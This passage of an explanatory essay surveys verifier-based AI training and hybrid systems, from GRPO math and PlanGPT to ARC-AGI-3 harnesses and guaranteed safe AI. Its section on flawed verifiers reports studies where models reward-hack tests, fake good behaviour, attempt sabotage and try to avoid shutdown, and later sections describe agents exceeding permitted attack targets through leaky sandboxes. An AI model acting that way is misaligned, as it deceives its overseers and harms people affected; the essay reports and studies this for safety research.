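5. An update to the model's parameters makes the answers above the average more likely and the others less likely.
6. The updated model answers the next question, and the process repeats.

The policy-gradient formula gives the direction of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

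Here *J* is the average reward, θ is the model's parameters, π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, *r* is the reward, and *b* is a baseline such as the group's average. The trainer adjusts the parameters to make each sampled answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference.

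Suppose the model has only two possible answers, a right one with probability *p* and a wrong one, and a single parameter sets the odds between them. The average push toward the right answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 when *p* is 10% and 0.001 when *p* is 0.1%. The push is weak when the right answer is rare because the verifier can reward that answer only when the model writes it. Over many small updates, raising *p* from 0.1% to 10% takes nearly 40 times as long as raising it from 10% to 90%.

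GRPO, a widely used training method, also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. If one answer in 16 is right, it gets a weight of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each right answer when eight are right. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. This happens in about 19% of groups when *p* is 10%, and in about 98% when *p* is 0.1%. A model can therefore learn very little from a verifier about answers it almost never proposes.

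### DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much this training can achieve with a model trained only to continue text and no worked examples written by people. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Rules checked the final results in mathematics, and a compiler and tests checked the code. Correct formatting earned a further reward.

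Training raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human participant's. The model took the test without the checking program. Its answers had become much longer, and it had begun to check its own work and try alternative approaches. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that similar training caused o1's jump in planning scores.

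Before this training, the model already solved about one AIME problem in six. DeepSeek notes that the model's original training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore already produce plausible candidate solutions, and the training selected the good ones.

Its successor, R1, went through several stages of training. The table compares scores before and after a stage that mainly rewarded checkable answers.

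| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,534 | 1,687 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard, general requests | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The gains carried over partly to science questions but hardly to general requests, where quality depends on what users prefer. The score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of such requests, rose to 92.3 only after a later stage that included rewards from a model of human preferences. This is weak support for the idea that reasoning learned with a verifier spreads to fields without one, although preference scores also reflect style.

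AlphaProof, the prover that Hubert and colleagues describe, learns in a similar loop, with Lean as the verifier. Its network learns from the proofs its search finds, so that the next search can go further. The training problems were millions of statements translated automatically from ordinary mathematics. A mistranslated statement can still be useful practice. For the hardest problems, the system also generates variants to train on, some of them easier, so the network has successes to learn from. AlphaProof still uses Lean when it works on a new problem, so its proofs keep their guarantee of correctness.

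### New ability or more dependable ability?

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, from creation, which extends what it can do. The formula suggests that training mostly elicits, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

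Pass@*k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained on a verifier's verdicts did better at one attempt, but the versions without this training overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model without the training led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

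With enough attempts, a model may also reach a right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on one benchmark, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They conclude that the model could already do this reasoning before training. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions outperformed its starting version at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training, or training over several turns, would extend a model's abilities.

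The replies questioned how the measurements were made. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that training helped at every number of attempts. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found that limits on answer length distort the comparison. At one common limit, an untrained model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished and a trained version left 12.2%, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Yang retested nine public models at such limits. Only one showed a real reversal, and only narrowly, and that result did not hold after a correction for running several tests.

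Yang then gave four models more space and tested them on 1,060 competition problems that the first model had not been trained on. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above its starting version.

| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
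| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Only the losses of the two small models were statistically supported. ProRL is an awkward case because, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), its developers argue that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems it previously could not. Both claims can be true, since a model can become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others.

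Training on a verifier's verdicts seems to help a model solve some problems while making it worse at others. Yang found two problems that the starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. The trained model did better on most of the hard problems, but it could no longer solve 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, because it kept returning to the same wrong answer. Showing it the first part of a correct solution helped it solve fewer than half of these. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise reports that models became able to solve some problems during training but lost the ability to solve a larger number as training continued.

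In the same work, however, training only on questions where all eight sampled answers were wrong still raised pass@256. If the baseline isn't the group's own average, training on such a group can make the wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers that weren't sampled.

Results for agents that use tools look better. In *KARL* (2026), an agent partly solved 37.2% of the prompts it had failed before training, and none of the prompts it had already solved became unsolved. But these prompts came from the training data, so the agent may have learned about those questions in particular.

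### An experiment with missing skills

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the model can do before training. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying them in turn to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134.

Qu first taught small models one or both operations, sometimes with examples that combined them. All the models then got the same training with verifiable rewards on problems that required two to four operations in a row. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems.

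| What the model had learned beforehand | Solved in one attempt, before → after | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the second row, the model performed each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so the program had nothing to reward. A hundred examples were enough to get the training started. But Gemma-3-1B improved from the same starting point, going from 0% to 47.6% of problems solved in one attempt. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. In the third row, the share solved within 64 attempts more than doubled,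 which also counts against the view that training only sharpens abilities the model already has. These are tiny models on an artificial task, though, and Qu does not claim the result holds for larger ones.

Other work finds that training can combine skills. In Park, Kaur and Arora's *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the skill carried over to problems with more numbers and differently structured solutions. Training on pairs of linked problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% in *Composition-RL* (2026). But accuracy stayed near zero on mathematics problems that required a new strategy in most of the settings that *OMEGA* (2025) tested.

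*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that training makes a model better at selecting answers where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. Training on a verifier's verdicts can thus extend that limit in steps, provided that each step starts from something the model sometimes gets right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes arranging training for this purpose.

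### Training on what the program does

A verdict of right or wrong carries little information. If VAL rejects a plan, the verdict alone doesn't identify which precondition failed. A record of what a simulator, planner or running program did contains far more information, and a model can learn by imitating it, even on problems it would never have solved itself.

An early example used VirtualHome, the simulated household from the section on robots. In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected experience there by planning toward goals and by exploring at random, then trained small language models on it. The models improved by about 64% on average over 18 tasks, such as keeping track of where objects were, and they answered without the simulator. Most of the tasks concerned objects, places and everyday activities, so they provide little evidence about fields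 very different from the simulated household.

PlanGPT is a language model trained from scratch on plans that LPG, the plan-repairing planner from an earlier section, wrote for 70,000 generated problems. Its developers gave the objects random names so that the model could not use the names as clues. Once trained, PlanGPT writes plans without a planner.

*A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) tested the model on competition problems in seven domains, checked every plan with VAL, and compared the model with Fast Downward in a fast mode that accepts any valid plan. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

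| Domain | PlanGPT | Fast Downward, fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 100 |
| Floortile | 97 | 34 |
| Zenotravel (passengers and aircraft) | 90 | 100 |
| Depot | 85 | 80 |
| Driverlog (drivers and trucks) | 80 | 100 |
| Satellite | 60 | 100 |
| Logistics | 43 | 100 |
| **Average** | **79** | **88** |

PlanGPT kept much of the planner's skill without the planner, and on Floortile it did far better than the fast mode. But the skill doesn't carry over even to other planning domains, because each domain has its own trained model, whereas a planner needs only a new domain file. Each model also has a maximum number of objects, which excludes the largest problems.

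Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (2025) on ordinary code and on records of what the Python interpreter did as it ran programs. For a program that sets `x` to 3, doubles it and then adds 1, the record shows 3, 6 and 7. The model is a world model in the sense used here because it learns to predict the state after each line. It can then step through a program without running it, which could help a coding agent foresee an error while the code is still incomplete. Meta presents the benefits for reasoning as early results. The model also had extensive training on verifiable rewards, so its good scores on coding benchmarks don't show how much the records contributed.

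Imitation also did well in Yang's controlled comparison, which started from one small model and used 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained on verifiable rewards fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on example solutions stayed ahead throughout. Worked examples therefore look better than verdicts for adding ability, at least for small models, but somebody or something has to produce them.

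### When the verifier is wrong

Flawed verifiers do more damage in training than in use, because the model learns from every answer they wrongly accept. On the hardest problems in the previous section's first example, the verifier accepted about ten wrong answers for every right one, so training on its verdicts there would mostly reinforce mistakes.

The same mechanism reinforces deliberate exploits. Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly 2% of the time and passes the tests by cheating 10% of the time. The program gives both a reward of 1, and the push toward each is proportional to how often it occurs, so the first push toward cheating is five times as strong. With further training, cheating becomes more common relative to honest solutions.

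DeepSeek used fixed rules for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit learned judges during training. It had no such rules for general requests, so it used rewards from a preference model, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, since longer training could lead to exploits. Fixed rules reduce the problem where good ones exist, but they can also have flaws. Habits learned in flawed environments may also persist after training, which is how Gui explains the models that kept searching for leaked answers.

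The habit can also spread to other behaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless exploits, such as gaming the grading of a poem. The models then exploited graders in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down. Because the models learned by imitation, the study doesn't show how readily training on verifiable rewards would produce the same effect.

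MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to normal practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. When the model began to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training corrected this in conversations, but the problems persisted in agentic tasks.

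When the model was told during training that the exploits were acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared, perhaps because cheating no longer meant breaking a rule. The researchers had supplied the exploits in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Inside or outside?

Current systems no longer divide neatly into those with an internal world model and those with an external one. R1-Zero solves problems without the answer key used in its training, and PlanGPT plans without LPG. By contrast, the language models in Tycho wrote the simulators they then used. Many coding agents use both kinds of model, because developers train the language model on test results and the agent runs tests again while it works.

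Training a model on a sound verifier's verdicts does not make the model sound, so what a user can rely on still depends on where the world model is. PlanGPT failed on about a fifth of the problems, and Abdelkader and colleagues needed VAL to find out which ones.

Where the knowledge is stored also matters when the facts change. If the council closes a bridge, the haulage firm can delete one road from its map, and the planner will avoid it from the next run. A model that learned the roads in training has no single entry to delete, so the firm would have to mention the closure in every prompt or retrain the model. Either way, it would still want to check the new routes against the updated map.

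## Do the successes of hybrid systems refute the skeptics or support them?

Engineers have put world models inside language models, in the surrounding software, and in both. Marcus, LeCun and Kambhampati interpret the results differently, partly because they made different predictions.

### Marcus and the harness

Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks need help from symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and ordinary programs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he lists AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve as neurosymbolic, along with any language model that calls a program.

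Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code Anthropic published by mistake on 31 March 2026. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. Marcus points to one file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, and concludes that Claude Code got better through such rules rather than through scaling, meaning training larger models on more data. In an interview published on 7 November, he said every company now does this and none will admit it, out of pride and because a simple story makes it easier to raise money.

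Lines of code are a poor measure of what each part contributes. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps in a loop would get lost, so builders wrote rules for each case. The loop was easy to write long before models could use it well, so better models must deserve much of the credit.

Claude Code also lacks the world model that Marcus asks for in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, which would hold explicit, directly retrievable knowledge about time, space, causes, people and objects. Infobae points out that the rules in the expert systems of the 1980s contained a specialist's knowledge. Today the model supplies that knowledge, and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. Marcus calls neurosymbolic AI only the starting point of the programme he set out in 2020.

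OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fits Marcus's hopes better, because it writes symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" but said the key question is how robust the ability is. Astra wrote the symbols itself, so this is stronger evidence for his view that symbols are useful than for the view that engineers must supply them.

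Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neuro-symbolic AI a "broad church". If it includes every model that runs code or writes symbolic notes, almost any success will count in its favour. A stricter test would be whether models can succeed without any outside program, and the frontier models that rivalled competition planners did so without tools.

### LeCun's two claims

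*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun still considers language models useful but not a route to real intelligence. His start-up, AMI Labs, is building learned world models instead. Marcus agrees that LeCun is right to look for world models but expects his to fall short because they are neural networks that nobody can read or reason with. Verify2Act, the robot system with a learned world model, partly supports both men. It completed more tasks, which favors LeCun's approach, but it could not guarantee its plans, which supports Marcus's objection.

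The successes of proof checkers and coding agents don't contradict LeCun's claim that language models won't lead to human-like intelligence, and he makes an exception for mathematics and code. His claim about danger is more open to challenge. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), in September he cited the limits of language models to question whether they could endanger humanity at all.

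Two weeks later, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported LeCun's explanation of the July attack on Hugging Face. He said that OpenAI's agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. This is a different argument, because if better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, the agents were capable enough to need them, and safety depended on the engineers' skill rather than the models' weakness.

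The agents also probably did more than they were told to do. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI ran the test on its own models and reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

### Kambhampati after the planning results

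The competition results contradict the 2024 claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that language models cannot plan by themselves, at least for frontier models that are given a problem's full rules. Corrêa and colleagues write that the question of whether language models can plan is "settling". Kambhampati and colleagues also claimed that language models are useful for proposing plans for an outside verifier to check, and that claim has held up well.

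Since then Kambhampati has concentrated on reasoning models. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) discusses o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as a new breed of model with its own strengths and limits. In July 2026 he gave an invited talk at a planning workshop, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*. Neither the paper, which predates the competition results, nor the talk's title withdraws the 2024 claim.

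Kambhampati has a possible defence in the original paper, which argues that a system that spends the same time on every token (a small unit of text) cannot be reasoning in a principled way, because hard questions should take longer than easy ones. This argument doesn't apply to reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before answering, and more for harder problems. He can therefore say that plain language models still can't plan. But anyone who took the claim in 2024 as a forecast about the AI products of 2026 would have been wrong.

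### Models with tools as the ordinary case

Some developers and researchers see little to argue about, because they never expected the model to work alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that tests usually measure a model together with its settings, prompts and harness. Corrêa and colleagues think it is more productive to ask what people should build with models that can plan, and they suggest combining them with classical planners.

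Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He is known for the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods exploiting more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge. His objection is weaker where the model writes the symbolic part itself, as Astra does.

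### Who earned the 99.9%?

Results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that Tycho played, show how hard it is to assign credit. In September 2026, the foundation that runs the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that are not public. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

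| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two figures that newspapers compared, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At high effort, the gap between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses is 45 points. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

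Neither harness includes a planner, a simulator or a verifier, so the gain came from better memory. OpenAI had explained the problem in July, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action, and once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared. Fixing both faults raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With Tycho's much fuller harness, it scored 100 on those games.

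A better model also makes a large difference when the harness stays the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra as the fair comparison, both in the Standard harness. It makes little sense to ask what share of the 99.9% is due to the model, because a harness can preserve only the plans that the model can make.

Astra built its world models itself. In its notes, it used a compact shorthand to track objects, rules and unfinished plans, such as that one mechanism should extend to length 3 and another retract to length 2. ARC Prize also ran it in a third harness, where it could execute code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one for the guards' patrols, and finally one that compared its predictions with what happened. The language model wrote both the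 simulator and the check on it, and the harness ran the code.

### Forecasts about models and forecasts about agents

"Language models will stall" and "AI agents will stall" sound alike, but the first can be right while the second is wrong.

| Forecast | What it is about | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks will need symbolic methods (Marcus) | How builders will make progress | Fits most agents on sale, though models now write many of the symbols |
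| Language models can't plan by themselves (Kambhampati, 2024) | Models without long reasoning | Right about most models of the time, wrong about frontier reasoning models that have the full rules |
| Language models won't lead to human-like intelligence (LeCun) | The limits of one architecture | Hybrid successes don't test it |
| Agents built on language models will fail at long, consequential tasks (premise 3 of the opening section) | Whole systems, including harness and tools | Wrong in mathematics, software and some cyber operations, open elsewhere |

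Only the last forecast is directly relevant to risk, because people deploy whole systems. Scores from the best available harness are the ones to use for judging what an agent could do, while scores from the Standard harness are more useful for deciding which architecture to fund.

### Where nobody can write the verifier

Hybrid systems have succeeded mostly in fields where a program can tell a good result from a bad one. ARC Prize says the games in its own benchmark are deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Marcus expects Astra to do best where people can verify results and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks.

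Such tasks are hard to verify for two reasons. Sometimes no one can predict the consequences. If the haulage firm asks an agent whether to open a second depot, the answer depends on fuel prices, competitors and customers over the next ten years, and the firm can make the decision only once. In other cases, no one can state the goal in a form that a program could score. The firm may want a fair rota for its drivers, but the drivers disagree about what is fair. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of essay writing, where the lack of a formal measure of quality makes it hard even to find out whether a model's criticism of its own drafts helps.

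Without a verifier, a hybrid system has nothing to check its candidate solutions against when it runs, and its developers have no reliable reward for training it.

One reply is that models can write the missing verifiers, as Astra did for its maze, just as they write the solvers in the approach Katz and colleagues favour. This helps most with the first difficulty, since an agent could build a model of the firm's demand and test it on the last five years of orders. It helps much less with the second. The agent in the gripper game had an accurate simulator but completed no levels because it guessed the goal wrong, and in that game the screen would at least have shown when a guess was right.

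Another reply is that agents can learn by trial, without any model written in advance. Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, so it doesn't need many trials when the game responds at once. Feedback in a business is slower and noisier. To have an 80% chance of detecting that evening deliveries raise customer retention from 80% to 84%, the firm would need about 1,500 customers in each of two groups. A firm with 200 customers can't learn this by trial, however capable its agent is.

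A human manager would have the same difficulty, which limits what the skeptics can conclude. The lack of a verifier is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon be far better than people at open-ended work, but a weaker reason to think they will be worse. The shadow evaluations of AI research are better evidence that they will be worse, because the agents wrote poor papers on questions that human researchers had handled well enough to submit their own papers.

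### Guaranteed safe AI

Outside verifiers might also make AI systems safer, since people can inspect them and use them to block bad plans. Marcus argues in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that nobody can really align language models, or make them reliably do what people intend, because they lack world models. They may harm someone even after a user tells them not to. An outside program that holds the rules would apply them every time.

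In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to build AI systems around this idea. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

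For the haulage firm, the world model would include the roads, the trucks and the strength of the bridges. The specification might require the chance of a truck damaging a bridge to stay below one in a million per trip, and no route could go to a driver without a proof that it meets this limit. In LLM-Modulo, by contrast, the critics mostly check whether a plan works. Dalrymple also designed a programme for ARIA, a British government research agency, that aimed to build a "gatekeeper" of this kind for other AI systems.

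The guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of harm is at most δ if the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability ε. In the worst case, harm is certain whenever the model is wrong, so all one can say is that

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + \varepsilon$$

If δ is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the map gives the wrong strength for a bridge, the total is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly reduce it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the model, and rank kinds of world model by how much assurance each can give.

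Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to descriptions, not to the physical world, that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. A proof that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would need a model of the human body. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will solve these problems in time. Supporters of formal verification can answer that engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with approximate models and wide safety margins, but those engineers usually have decades of failures to learn from.

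Since 2024, programs that write proofs have improved faster than many expected, as the VERINA results show, but the other two parts have improved less. VIRF, the system against household accidents, has all three parts on a small scale, but its clean record in simulation depended on scene descriptions that people had checked and largely on safety rules that people had written. Proving that a plan obeys the rules now looks like the easier part, which is roughly what the critics expected.

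Not every outside part makes a system easier to inspect. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a puzzle solver that has no neural network and whose reasoning a person can read in full. But the harness with which Astra scored 99.9% preserves reasoning that is hidden from ARC Prize. In the Standard harness, where Astra scored lower, the testers could read every note it carried forward.

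### A check for success is not a check for harm

Most verifiers in hybrid systems test whether a plan succeeds, so a plan that succeeds by harming someone passes. A route checker will approve a delivery stop that blocks an ambulance entrance if nobody has written a rule against it. An attacker's verifier only has to check whether the break-in worked.

Suppose a model alone finds a working plan for 20% of its tasks, and a verifier raises this to 80% and withholds every plan that would fail. Suppose also that 2% of working plans harm a bystander, and that 10% of failed plans cause an accident when someone carries them out.

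| | Without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user: tasks that end in harm | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Attacker: attacks that succeed | 20% | 80% |

The verifier makes the honest user's system about five times safer by preventing accidents, but it also makes the attacker four times as successful. The share of the honest user's tasks in which a working plan harms a bystander also rises, from 0.4% to 1.6%. If failed plans caused accidents less often, the verifier could increase total harm even for honest users.

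A check for harm needs its own specification, which is usually harder to write than one for success. A delivery firm can define a successful delivery in one line, but to check for harm it would have to foresee each way a delivery could hurt someone. People also have to leave the check on. A company can run every plan through a safety verifier before its agents act, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can attach a verifier for success and leave out the one for harm.
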